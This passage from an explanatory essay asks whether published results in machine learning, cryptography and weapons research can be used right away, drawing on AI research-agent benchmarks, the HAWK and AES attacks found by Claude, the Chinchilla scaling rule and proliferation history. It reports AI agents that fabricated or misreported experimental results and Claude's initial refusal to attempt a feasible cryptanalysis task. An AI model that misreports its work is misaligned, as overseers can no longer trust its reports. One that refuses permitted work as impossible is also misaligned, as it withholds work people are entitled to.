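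The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, but the agent had dropped its best ideas after small, weak experiments. On the personas question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. On the other question, it tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, rejected them all, and concluded that no method of this kind would work. One reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agent finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unused.

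The Glasgow physicists had also settled too soon for a poor result, but they knew that somebody had measured a higher value. The agent had no assurance that its questions had good answers. Someone reproducing a published result has that assurance, so these failures probably make agents look worse at replication than they are.

Kirgis and colleagues describe other limits of their study. It covers only two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the main researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their judgement. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days instead of leaving much of it unspent. They could not test Anthropic's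 strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

A larger test in the natural sciences and computing also went badly. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own papers, and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. More seriously for anyone relying on such agents, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misreported results, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

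### Do models need to hear experts talk?

Harry Collins, who studied the laser and sapphire laboratories, explains why models might copy well and judge badly. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge forms mostly in conversation within small groups of experts and is written down only later, if at all. Language models learn from text, so they lack this knowledge at the frontier of a field.

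Their main example is a paper that challenged the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one physicist who read it said it was professionally done. The physicists Collins surveyed still recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style and subject seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne say researchers pick up nearly all of these criteria from their colleagues. A model might learn some of them from patterns in published text, but physicists would not trust a purely statistical rule, because it would also reject every radical idea that turned out to be right.

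Collins and Thorne apply the same reasoning to the TEA laser. Builders copied the short lead from one another before the explanation for it appeared in print. A model trained after the explanation was published would have learned about it. Collins and Thorne think many apparent gains in language models' reasoning come from people writing more down or developers correcting the models by hand. Meanwhile, scientists keep producing knowledge that nobody has written down yet.

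The rise in PaperBench scores doesn't count against this view. The papers date from 2024, and their code has been public long enough to be in newer models' training data. Collins and Thorne also accept that machines can do well in fields where experts agree so completely on methods that research becomes solving set puzzles. Rebuilding a program from a well-specified paper may be close to this kind of work.

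PaperRepro's results are harder to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's argument. The agent improved most when it could run its program, and what it learned from doing so came from neither speech nor the published literature. Collins and Thorne mainly treat language models as readers of text, but an agent can also do experiments. In machine learning the experiment is itself a program, so an agent has direct access to the apparatus, which it would not have had in a laser laboratory. It could discover the equivalent of a short lead by trying different lengths.

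Kirgis and colleagues' work supports Collins and Thorne better, but only in part. The AI reviewers that the agent consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so they had evidently learned a good deal about what makes research convincing. But they mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agent treated them all alike. Judging which of 20 criticisms matters most is a skill that researchers could pick up from one another's conversation. Other failures had nothing to do with missing conversation, since the agent also ignored plain written instructions, including a limit on the paper's length.

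AI agents may eventually gain access to spoken knowledge. Collins and Thorne say that a model could soon listen to a community of experts and learn from what they say, though they think it would still lack the general training that physicists receive first. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models inferred tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and conversations. What they inferred from conversations was more useful than what the experts wrote when asked to explain themselves. If this works for machine learning engineers, their employer could record meetings and messages and pass much of their know-how to its own agents, but outsiders would not have the recordings.

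Philosophers also disagree about whether a model can have tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes Budding's argument that language models can, in a sense that depends on a system's internal organisation. Tacit knowledge in this sense would not help an agent whose training data lacks the relevant facts, so for reproducing a paper, it matters more whether the agent can find out what it is missing.

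Collins and Thorne describe themselves as "analysts not prophets", and the models they questioned about vaccines and autism date from spring 2025. Even so, their argument explains why an agent that is very good at whatever people have written down can still have trouble recognising what matters in new work, a problem the benchmarks can easily hide.

### How small the tests are

Nearly all this evidence comes from experiments that need very little computing. PaperBench gave each agent one Nvidia A10 processor, and the programs they submitted ran for five and a half minutes on average. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that covers the whole process from idea to experiment, is also meant to be feasible on one processor. According to Meta's logbook, idle servers in the OPT cluster cost $2,500 an hour. At that rate, the $20 that participants in the ICML event received would not have paid for one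 minute. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested used hundreds of processor-hours, which is a lot for these tests.

Meta's OPT-175B needed 992 A100 processors for 33 days of useful work, or about 786,000 processor-hours. PaperBench agents had one A10, a slower processor, for 12 hours, so OPT-175B used roughly 65,000 times as many processor-hours. Raff had access to computing clusters but never reproduced a paper that needed one. Raff suspected that either cluster software was immature or papers left out too much about how the clusters were organised, but did not have the data to tell which.

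Some problems appear only in large runs, as the BLOOM and PaLM teams found. An agent working on one processor would never see them, so its score can't show whether it could solve them.

The closest thing to a large-scale example comes from OpenAI. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 the company credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to post-train a smaller model and saving its researchers several weeks. But OpenAI's staff could give the model their own code, tools and advice, which an outsider working from a published paper would not have.

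The cost of a large run also limits the method that helped PaperRepro most, which was letting its agent run a program, see what went wrong and try again many times. Meta's engineers had time for only one full-length run of OPT-175B, and an agent in their place would have had the same limit.

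## Which results can be used as soon as they are known?

An agent can learn by trial and error only when each trial takes few resources, and published results differ enormously in how much a trial requires. An idea-limited result is one that others were missing only because they didn't have the idea, so it is easy to use once they know it. An execution-limited result remains hard to reproduce after the idea is public, because it needs compute, data and engineering skill. Most results in machine learning fall somewhere between these two extremes.

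A rough way to place a result on the scale is the ratio

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{use}}}{C_{\text{discovery}}}$$

where $C_{\text{use}}$ is everything a reader spends after publication to get the result working, including compute, data, labour and failed attempts, and $C_{\text{discovery}}$ is what the original researchers spent on the same things. If $R$ is close to zero, the idea was most of what the reader lacked. If it is close to one, the publication saved the reader almost nothing. It can also exceed one, when using the result means building something much larger than the original experiments.

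The discovery cost is usually the harder number to find. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing behind 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in their open-weight models. Papers seldom report failed experiments, so Barnett treats the estimates as lower bounds on the computing the researchers used. Underestimating the discovery cost makes $R$ too high, so the result looks more execution-limited than it is.

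The ratio also does not measure absolute cost. A trick that cost $100 to find and costs $100 to use has an $R$ of one, yet almost anyone can afford to use it. Anyone worried about misuse therefore needs to know $C_{\text{use}}$ as well.

### Prompts and small add-ons

Chain-of-thought prompting could be used almost as soon as it was known. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model solves more problems if its prompt contains a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. With eight such examples, the PaLM model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from about 18% to 57%. A reader with access to a similar model could try this in an afternoon by typing prompts. The method did little for small models, though, so it depended on someone having already paid to train a large one.

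Low-rank fine-tuning, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, takes some programming. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. This method leaves them alone and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, a square matrix holds about 151 million weights. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, together they hold 98,304 weights, about 1,500 times fewer. An engineer can add this method to existing training code in a few dozen lines, but still needs a model that someone has already trained and enough memory to hold it.

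Nobody seems to have totalled what either discovery cost, so $R$ is unknown for both. The absolute cost of use is plainly small.

### The attack on HAWK

There are better figures for a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May 2026 HAWK became one of nine candidates in the third round of a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

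HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a grid in disguise, and an attacker has to undo the disguise. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate the cost of the hardest step as

$$2^{0.292\,\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of dimensions the attacker must search at once. Halving $\beta$ therefore reduces the cost to its square root.

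Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown how an attacker could do this with an extra symmetry of the grid, but they did not have a usable one, and their work did not threaten HAWK at the time. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a way to get one. Earlier attacks of this kind had relied on complex conjugation, a standard symmetry of the number system behind HAWK. Claude used a different symmetry of the same system, which replaces a certain number $\zeta$ with $-\zeta$. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a challenge, $\beta$ fell from 211 to 129. By the formula, the hardest step then takes about 16 million times less computation.

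The discovery took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use, according to Anthropic. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic published a program along with the paper, and The Hacker News gives its expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, recovering a key costs less than $20, which makes $R$ about 0.0002. A reader with only the paper would also have had to write the program, which could take a specialist weeks but would not require another discovery.

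Nobody can carry out this attack on the full-size versions, so for a forger it remains execution-limited. Straznickas and Weis estimate that attacking HAWK-512 would still take up to $2^{108}$ elementary operations, and a machine performing $10^{18}$ of them a second would need about ten million years.

The designers could use the same result immediately, because they only had to decide whether HAWK was still worth proposing. They concluded that doubling its parameters would repair it but make it uncompetitive. They withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack, and NIST now lists it as withdrawn. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had weeks to check it, and the one-day interval overstates how quickly a reader can act.

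The $100,000 also paid for only the last step. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He thinks the final step is often easier because "you know where you want to go". Counting the earlier work as part of the discovery would make $R$ even smaller.

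### Training runs stay expensive

GPT-3 belongs near the execution end, although its unadjusted $R$ is only 0.12, based on Rethink Priorities' whole-project cost estimates of $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Newer processors could have brought a sixfold gain. Without it, Meta might have spent about $36 million, and $R$ would have been about 0.73. Both cost estimates have wide ranges, so neither ratio is precise.

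A ratio in dollars needs a date because it falls as hardware improves, even if readers learn nothing more from the paper. The final training runs of GPT-3 and OPT-175B used about the same number of arithmetic operations, so by that measure the GPT-3 paper saved Meta nothing.

By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model in 2025 took roughly $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations, about 30 to 300 times as many as GPT-3 needed. Even if a lab published every setting of such a run, anyone reproducing the model would still have to do nearly all of that computation.

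### The Chinchilla result

DeepMind's Chinchilla result, named after the model that tested it, concerns how large a team should make a model and how much text it should use, given a fixed amount of computing. One part of the result takes far fewer resources than the other.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised that a team with ten times the computing should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered the learning rate on the same schedule in every run and used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. The learning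 rate was still too high at those points, so the losses looked worse than those of a properly scheduled short run, which skewed the advice towards larger models.

The new result reduces to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, training $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $C = 6ND$ operations, or about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3. Setting $D = 20N$ turns the equation into $C = 120N^2$, so

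$$N = \sqrt{\frac{3.15 \times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 51 \text{ billion}$$

and $D$ is about 1 trillion.

| | GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | The same budget at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.02 trillion |
| Operations | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Size of the weights at 16 bits each | 350 gigabytes | 102 gigabytes |
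| Loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula | 2.00 | 1.96 |

A team could make this change by editing two numbers in its plan, and the ratio doesn't have to be exactly right. Halving the model again, to about 26 billion parameters, and doubling the text gives a predicted loss of 1.95. The model sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended differed by a similar amount depending on the method they used, from 40 to 70 billion parameters for the computing that DeepMind had spent on its earlier model Gopher.

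The rule also holds despite an error in the published record. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts printed in the Chinchilla paper differ by as much as 15.2% from those implied by the printed model designs. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. A misprinted learning rate can ruin a training run, but an error of this size in the Chinchilla paper would hardly have changed anyone's plans.

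DeepMind used a great deal of computation to find the rule. Barnett estimates that the experiments took $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a third of the computation used to train GPT-3. DeepMind then confirmed the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took another $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations, the same amount as Gopher. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on a broad test of academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

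Readers got the rule for free, but they still had to do the training. Meta had spent about $1.7 million on a run with GPT-3's computing budget, and the new plan requires more than three times as much text. The smaller model is easier to divide among processors, which saves some engineering, but it does not prevent broken servers, overflows or bugs.

The saving also grows with the compute budget. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the older advice to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and by a factor of four at PaLM's. The companies with the largest clusters therefore gained most from the rule, even though anyone could read it.

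Those companies soon stopped following the rule. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so a developer who expects many users may prefer to train a small model for much longer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) works out this trade-off and notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the rule recommends.

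The same result can fall at either end of the scale, depending on what counts as "use". The table compares only the amount of computing, measured in operations.

| Published result | What the reader does with it | Discovery | Use | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | Chooses the size of a model | 1.05 × 10²³ | Almost none | About 0 |
| Chinchilla rule | Trains that model on GPT-3's budget | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3 |
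| The transformer | Trains a model the size of GPT-3 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.14 × 10²³ | About 7,900 |

The discovery figures are Barnett's. Counting the run that confirmed the Chinchilla prediction would lower the figure of 3 to about 0.5. The transformer paper described a design that readers could program in days, and the design became far more powerful when others trained it with thousands of times more compute than its inventors had used.

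### What a bare announcement gives away

An announcement can be useful even if it leaves out the method, because rivals who learn that something is possible may change what they work on.

If a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked, it is worth starting only if the chance of success is above 20%. A company that puts the chance at 10% won't start it. If a rival then announces that it has succeeded, the company may raise its estimate to 90% and start the next day. The announcement doesn't lower the project's cost, so it doesn't help a group that can't raise the $10 million. This example fits Cottier's finding that DeepMind and Google lacked conviction more than they lacked resources.

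An announcement can also narrow the search. If one of ten equally likely methods works, a team will need to test 5.5 of them on average to find it. If the announcement rules out eight, the average falls to 1.5. OpenAI's announcement of o1 narrowed the search somewhat by naming reinforcement learning, but it left several forms of it to try.

Anthropic's account of its cryptography work shows how much a belief about feasibility can matter. The company asked Claude for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude at first refused to try, writing that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on the known attacks. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. Although the message contained no cryptography, Claude then reorganised its search around new ideas. It found a faster attack after several more days and a few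 similar messages. In the company's work on attacking HAWK, one agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. An agent that starts on either problem today can read that somebody has succeeded.

HAWK may already be an example of this. Leiden University reports that a person reached results similar to Claude's later in the week of the announcement. Leiden's account fits two explanations. The person may have known about Claude's attack, in which case knowing that it existed may have helped, or they may have worked independently, in which case the idea was about to come out anyway and Anthropic's announcement made little difference.

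Knowing that a result is possible helps most when the result depends mostly on an idea, because someone who knows the goal and believes it can be reached may be able to work out the rest. When a result depends mostly on execution, wealthy organisations are the main ones to learn from an announcement, which shows them which expensive project is worth funding.

### Files, ciphers and molecules

Some results require enormous effort once and almost none afterwards. Training a model like GPT-3 costs millions of dollars, but the finished weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that running BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size, on rented machines for 24 hours would cost $240 and produce 150 million English words. Doing so would also take about three months of work by a very strong computer science graduate with some training in language models.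 Buying the same amount of text through OpenAI's paid service would have cost about $4,000 and required almost no skill.

A paper describing such a model is therefore execution-limited, while the model's weights are cheap to use, so the classification has to apply to each paper, program or file released. It also depends on how much someone plans to use what is released. Rethink Priorities estimated that the largest plausible deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million in computing, about a fifth of the cost of developing one.

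The AES attack is the reverse case, because it was much easier to discover than it would be to carry out. Discovering it cost about $100,000 in model use, like the attack on HAWK. Carrying it out would require the victim to encrypt about $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, which nobody could arrange, and it works only on seven of the cipher's ten rounds. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, whereas anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the program and signing a message with the recovered key. $C_{\text{use}}$ should also include the work of checking, since a reader who can't tell whether a result is right may waste money on it.

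Some results are easy to produce on a computer but hard to use outside it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an exercise in which drug-design software proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The researchers did not make any of them. A molecule on the list can harm someone only after it is manufactured, which requires materials, equipment and practical chemistry. Such a result looks idea-limited if we count only the work done on the computer. If we count every step up to the harm, the hardest step accounts for most of the work, and making the computation easier may barely reduce the total.

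### Can anyone tell before publication?

Discoverers already have some of the information they need to judge whether others could use a result immediately. They know how much their last successful attempt cost, apart from the rest of the project, and they could ask a colleague or an AI agent that had no part in the work to repeat it from the draft alone. Anthropic had already run its program on two HAWK-256 keys, so it knew almost exactly how much recovering a key would cost others. DeepMind could have predicted that people would be able to apply the Chinchilla rule for free but would still have to pay for the training.

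Researchers may not know what hardware their readers already have. Barnett studied 36 innovations and found that about half could have been developed with no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 processors, so a university laboratory could have repeated much of that research. Nine of the 36 needed almost no arithmetic to develop, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations. But several of those nine were methods for dividing a model among many processors, which a company with a large cluster can adopt easily but which are useless to anyone without one.

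The cost of using a result can also fall after publication. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. If that continued, a project that needs $6 million of computing today would need about $8,000 worth in six years. A result that is execution-limited when it is published may not stay that way, and its authors can't take it back once it becomes cheap to use.

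Partial results are harder still to judge. *Hawk* (Pulles, 2025) presented the work on symmetries at NIST's own conference on 26 September 2025, ten months before Anthropic published the attack. That work openly described what an attacker would need. In its report on the second round, quoted by Straznickas and Weis, NIST judged that earlier techniques for problems of this type "currently appear inapplicable" to the number systems HAWK uses, but it asked for more analysis of that point. NIST advanced HAWK in May 2026, and by the end of June HAWK's designers had seen the attack. Reviewers of the 2025 work could not have estimated what using it would take, because that depended on whether anyone would find the symmetry an attacker needed.

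## Has missing know-how kept weapons from spreading?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of what outsiders could do with a dangerous result on paper. Sociologists who studied the weapons laboratories argued that much of the ability needed to build these weapons had never been written down. Many people had believed after the Second World War that the atomic bomb depended on a secret that a spy could carry abroad on a few pages. If the sociologists are right, missing know-how has helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and it might slow the misuse of other published results.

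### What the bomb designers could not write down

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They begin with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. By early 1943 its physicists understood the basic idea well, and some expected the rest to be easy. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of the hardest problems were in practical engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that part of what the physicists lacked may have been ordinary written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy.

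They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, without discussing anything classified. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said these only approximated what happened in an explosion. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured result came within 25% of it. They relied on what they called judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust and whether a small flaw in a component mattered. One designer had tried and failed to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook. Newcomers learned by working alongside senior colleagues, who reviewed their proposals. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

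The minority of designers who favoured a ban on nuclear testing accepted that judgment mattered, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. The view was therefore not confined to the many designers who opposed a ban and so had a reason to say that calculations were not enough. A stronger reason to doubt this evidence is that nearly all of these people had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a simpler weapon might require less judgment.

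### Copying a bomb from the plans

If written knowledge were enough to build nuclear weapons, a country with detailed plans should have found it much easier than the Americans did. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

| Country | What it had from an earlier programme | Start of programme to first test | First atomic test to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942–1945: 3 years | 7 years |
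| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description from a spy | 1945–1949: 4 years | 4 years |
| United Kingdom | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947–1952: 5 years | 5 years |
| France | No known design | 1955–1960: 5 years | 8 years |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, but no detailed design | About 1955–1964: 9 years | 3 years |

All the later programmes took longer than the first to test an atomic bomb, but these timelines are weak evidence about know-how. Britain had the most personal contact with the Americans and still took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. Britain had fewer resources for making nuclear material, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. The timelines also include the time spent producing that material, so they can't show how long it took to learn to build the weapon itself. Three of the four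 later countries developed a hydrogen bomb faster after their first atomic test than the United States had, and MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for that step.

The work that the copiers had to repeat is more informative. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design, recalled that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans, despite having the spy's information. He asked for 70 people, had to explain why he needed so many, and eventually needed many times that number. A team working from stolen papers might have repeated the calculations anyway, to check that the papers were genuine. The British scientists wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work done at Los Alamos. They still had to solve many practical problems again, and by 1952 more than 1,000 staff were working on the weapon.

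Pakistan may have had even better instructions. American officials said China had given it the complete design of a weapon that China had already tested. According to one account, Pakistan still needed several years to master part of the design.

All these countries eventually built nuclear weapons, however, and each one that held a test seems to have succeeded the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process and may give others time to notice it. In their cases, governments that were willing to spend heavily were delayed by years. The cases are weaker evidence of how often missing know-how stopped a programme altogether, because most of the well-documented programmes succeeded.

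The later countries also learned, without needing any plans, that a bomb could be built. Hiroshima proved this to the Soviet government, which immediately turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could build one.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, although people often say they can't be because the knowledge is now public. Written knowledge can't be uninvented, they say, but a skill decays if nobody practises it and can die out if its holders don't train successors. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, they think someone who found the old diagrams would have to reinvent much of the rest.

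They claim that rebuilding would take enough time and effort to give inspectors a chance of detecting it, not that it would be impossible. Later builders would still know that such weapons had worked, and they could learn related skills from civilian nuclear power.

Some evidence comes from a three-year pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958. Former staff recalled that people increasingly trusted their calculations during the pause, especially as experienced colleagues left. When testing resumed, the laboratories found they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. This shows that judgment can deteriorate within a few years, but the laboratories kept working throughout, and no country has yet tried to rebuild an arsenal after a gap of two generations.

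Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with eliminating its materials and institutions.

### A design from public sources

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had tested the opposite view in the 1960s. In its Nth Country Experiment, it asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified records, two physicists with recent doctorates began in the spring of 1964, and a third joined a year later. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers. The project was meant to last one year but took three, partly because they chose a harder type of design that they found more interesting. They were ready for an imaginary test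 in April 1967.

The managers made the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the physicists might have learned from a facial expression that they were on the right track. This made the experiment an unusually careful test of what people could learn from written material alone.

Whether the design would have worked is less clear. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that censors removed the main conclusions from the public report. In the surviving fragments, the laboratory's reviewers disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence of success. Records the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken that conclusion. James Frank, who edited the report, told officials that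 the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. Neither record shows how large an explosion the reviewers expected or how certain they were.

If the laboratory was right, three capable people could produce a basic design without years of working beside an experienced designer. That counts against the idea that every weapon needs the kind of judgment that MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees described. But the three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also had twenty years of published research that the Los Alamos scientists had lacked, and they knew from the start that a bomb could be built.

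The experiment reveals much less about manufacture, where the Soviet and British teams had much of their trouble. The physicists handed over a document and never had to make a component. They assumed that their imaginary country had the necessary factories. An appendix estimated that the plants for making the nuclear material would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run them. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists specialists in several fields, and institutions able to manage a large construction project, among the things a country needs. Frank told officials that a stolen set of blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

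### Biological weapons and the people who make them

Biology seems to be a harder case for the view that missing know-how keeps weapons from spreading, because it doesn't require rare nuclear material or a reactor. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Vogel argues that hands-on skill matters there too. The main example is a synthetic polio virus that researchers in New York State made in 2002 from commercially available materials. Their published description caused alarm about terrorism, but one step depended on recognising by eye and other senses when a preparation was ready. Vogel reports that people without this skill failed to repeat the experiment even with the written instructions and free access to the materials. The skill was hard to acquire even for specialists in the virus.

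The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the organisation as well as individual skill. She argues that management and working conditions determine whether people can share what they know, according to a set of reviews of her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Researchers adapt written procedures to their own laboratories and rarely record the changes, so a newcomer often needs someone to demonstrate them. This is harder in a team whose members distrust each other or lack a common technical language.

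The American programme suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning, political interference and secrecy encouraged staff to follow approved procedures and sometimes to fake results. These problems made the Soviet programme inefficient, but it still produced very large quantities of biological agents. A state that kept paying could obtain weapons despite poor organisation.

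Small groups can't compensate with money in the same way. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) finds similar obstacles in South Africa's programme and in the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy makes them worse, because people who are hiding their work can't freely consult others or share what they learn. The same document can therefore be far more useful to an established laboratory than to a secretive group of beginners, depending on the reader's absorptive capacity, meaning an existing ability to understand and apply outside knowledge.

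### Can a buyer skip the skill?

Critics reply that people no longer need to learn many of these skills, because they can buy them. Vogel, who disagrees, calls this the "deskilling" view, in which automation and standard methods let people with little training do what once took an expert. Commercial services can take over whole steps, and training spreads the remaining skills to more people. The US government took a similar position in its 2009 strategy on biological threats, predicting that the barriers of expertise and cost would keep falling.

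Vogel's reply draws partly on long-term studies of commercial biotechnology, in which an innovation typically took 35 years to become useful. Vogel acknowledges that those studies did not cover weapons. Companies that need a reliable product may also have higher standards than someone who wants to cause harm. Another of Vogel's examples supports both sides. In 2008 the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that it had built the genome of a small bacterium. It took ten researchers several years, which suggests that skill still mattered, but three specialised companies did some of the work.

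MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how Iraq tried to make up for missing nuclear weapons skills by collecting the open literature, buying advanced equipment from Western companies and obtaining relevant computer programs. When war broke out in 1991, after about fifteen years of effort, it still had no weapon. A shortage of skilled people was one of its main weaknesses, and an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its easier route to nuclear material. The case shows that packaged tools had not replaced skill by then, but not how much time they saved.

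Such evidence also goes out of date. In 2012 biologists introduced a much faster and more precise way to edit DNA. Eden and colleagues asked in 2016 whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold given tools like this, and left the question open. The answer probably differs from one step to the next. A kit can remove the need for skill at one step while leaving the user stuck at another, and a published method becomes more useful whenever someone makes a kit or tool for the step where readers had been stuck.

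### Software is easier to practise on

The biggest difference between machine learning and both kinds of weapon is that practice is cheaper in machine learning. Nuclear tests were expensive and rare, and each explosion destroyed nearby instruments. Designers often learned the overall result without knowing exactly what had produced it. A training program can record the loss at every step, and engineers can return to a checkpoint and try something else.

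Code can also be copied more reliably than a weapon. Weapons staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product, because factory workers filled the gaps with their own knowledge. Training code can be copied exactly. It may behave differently on another machine, but a programmer can usually find that out by running it. Public code would also survive a two-generation pause much better than a designer's judgment would.

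A beginner can train a small model several times and learn from each failure, but no aspiring bomb designer could practice this way. So we should expect people to overcome a lack of tacit knowledge faster in software than they did in weapons, at least when the whole task is done on a computer. Work that ends in a laboratory, such as making a molecule designed on a computer, still faces the obstacles Vogel describes. Teams with time for only one full-length training run, like Meta's with OPT-175B, are also closer to the bomb designer's position because they can't repeat the full run.

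## How dangerous is a written result?

A published result adds danger only if it lets someone do harm that they could not have done otherwise. Counterfactual uplift is how much more a reader can do with a publication than without it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the "marginal risk" of releasing an AI model as the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Researchers can measure this in an uplift study by comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

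Uplift depends on the reader. The spy's description that the Soviet bomb designers received would have been useless to someone without a laboratory.

### Attackers and defenders read the same paper

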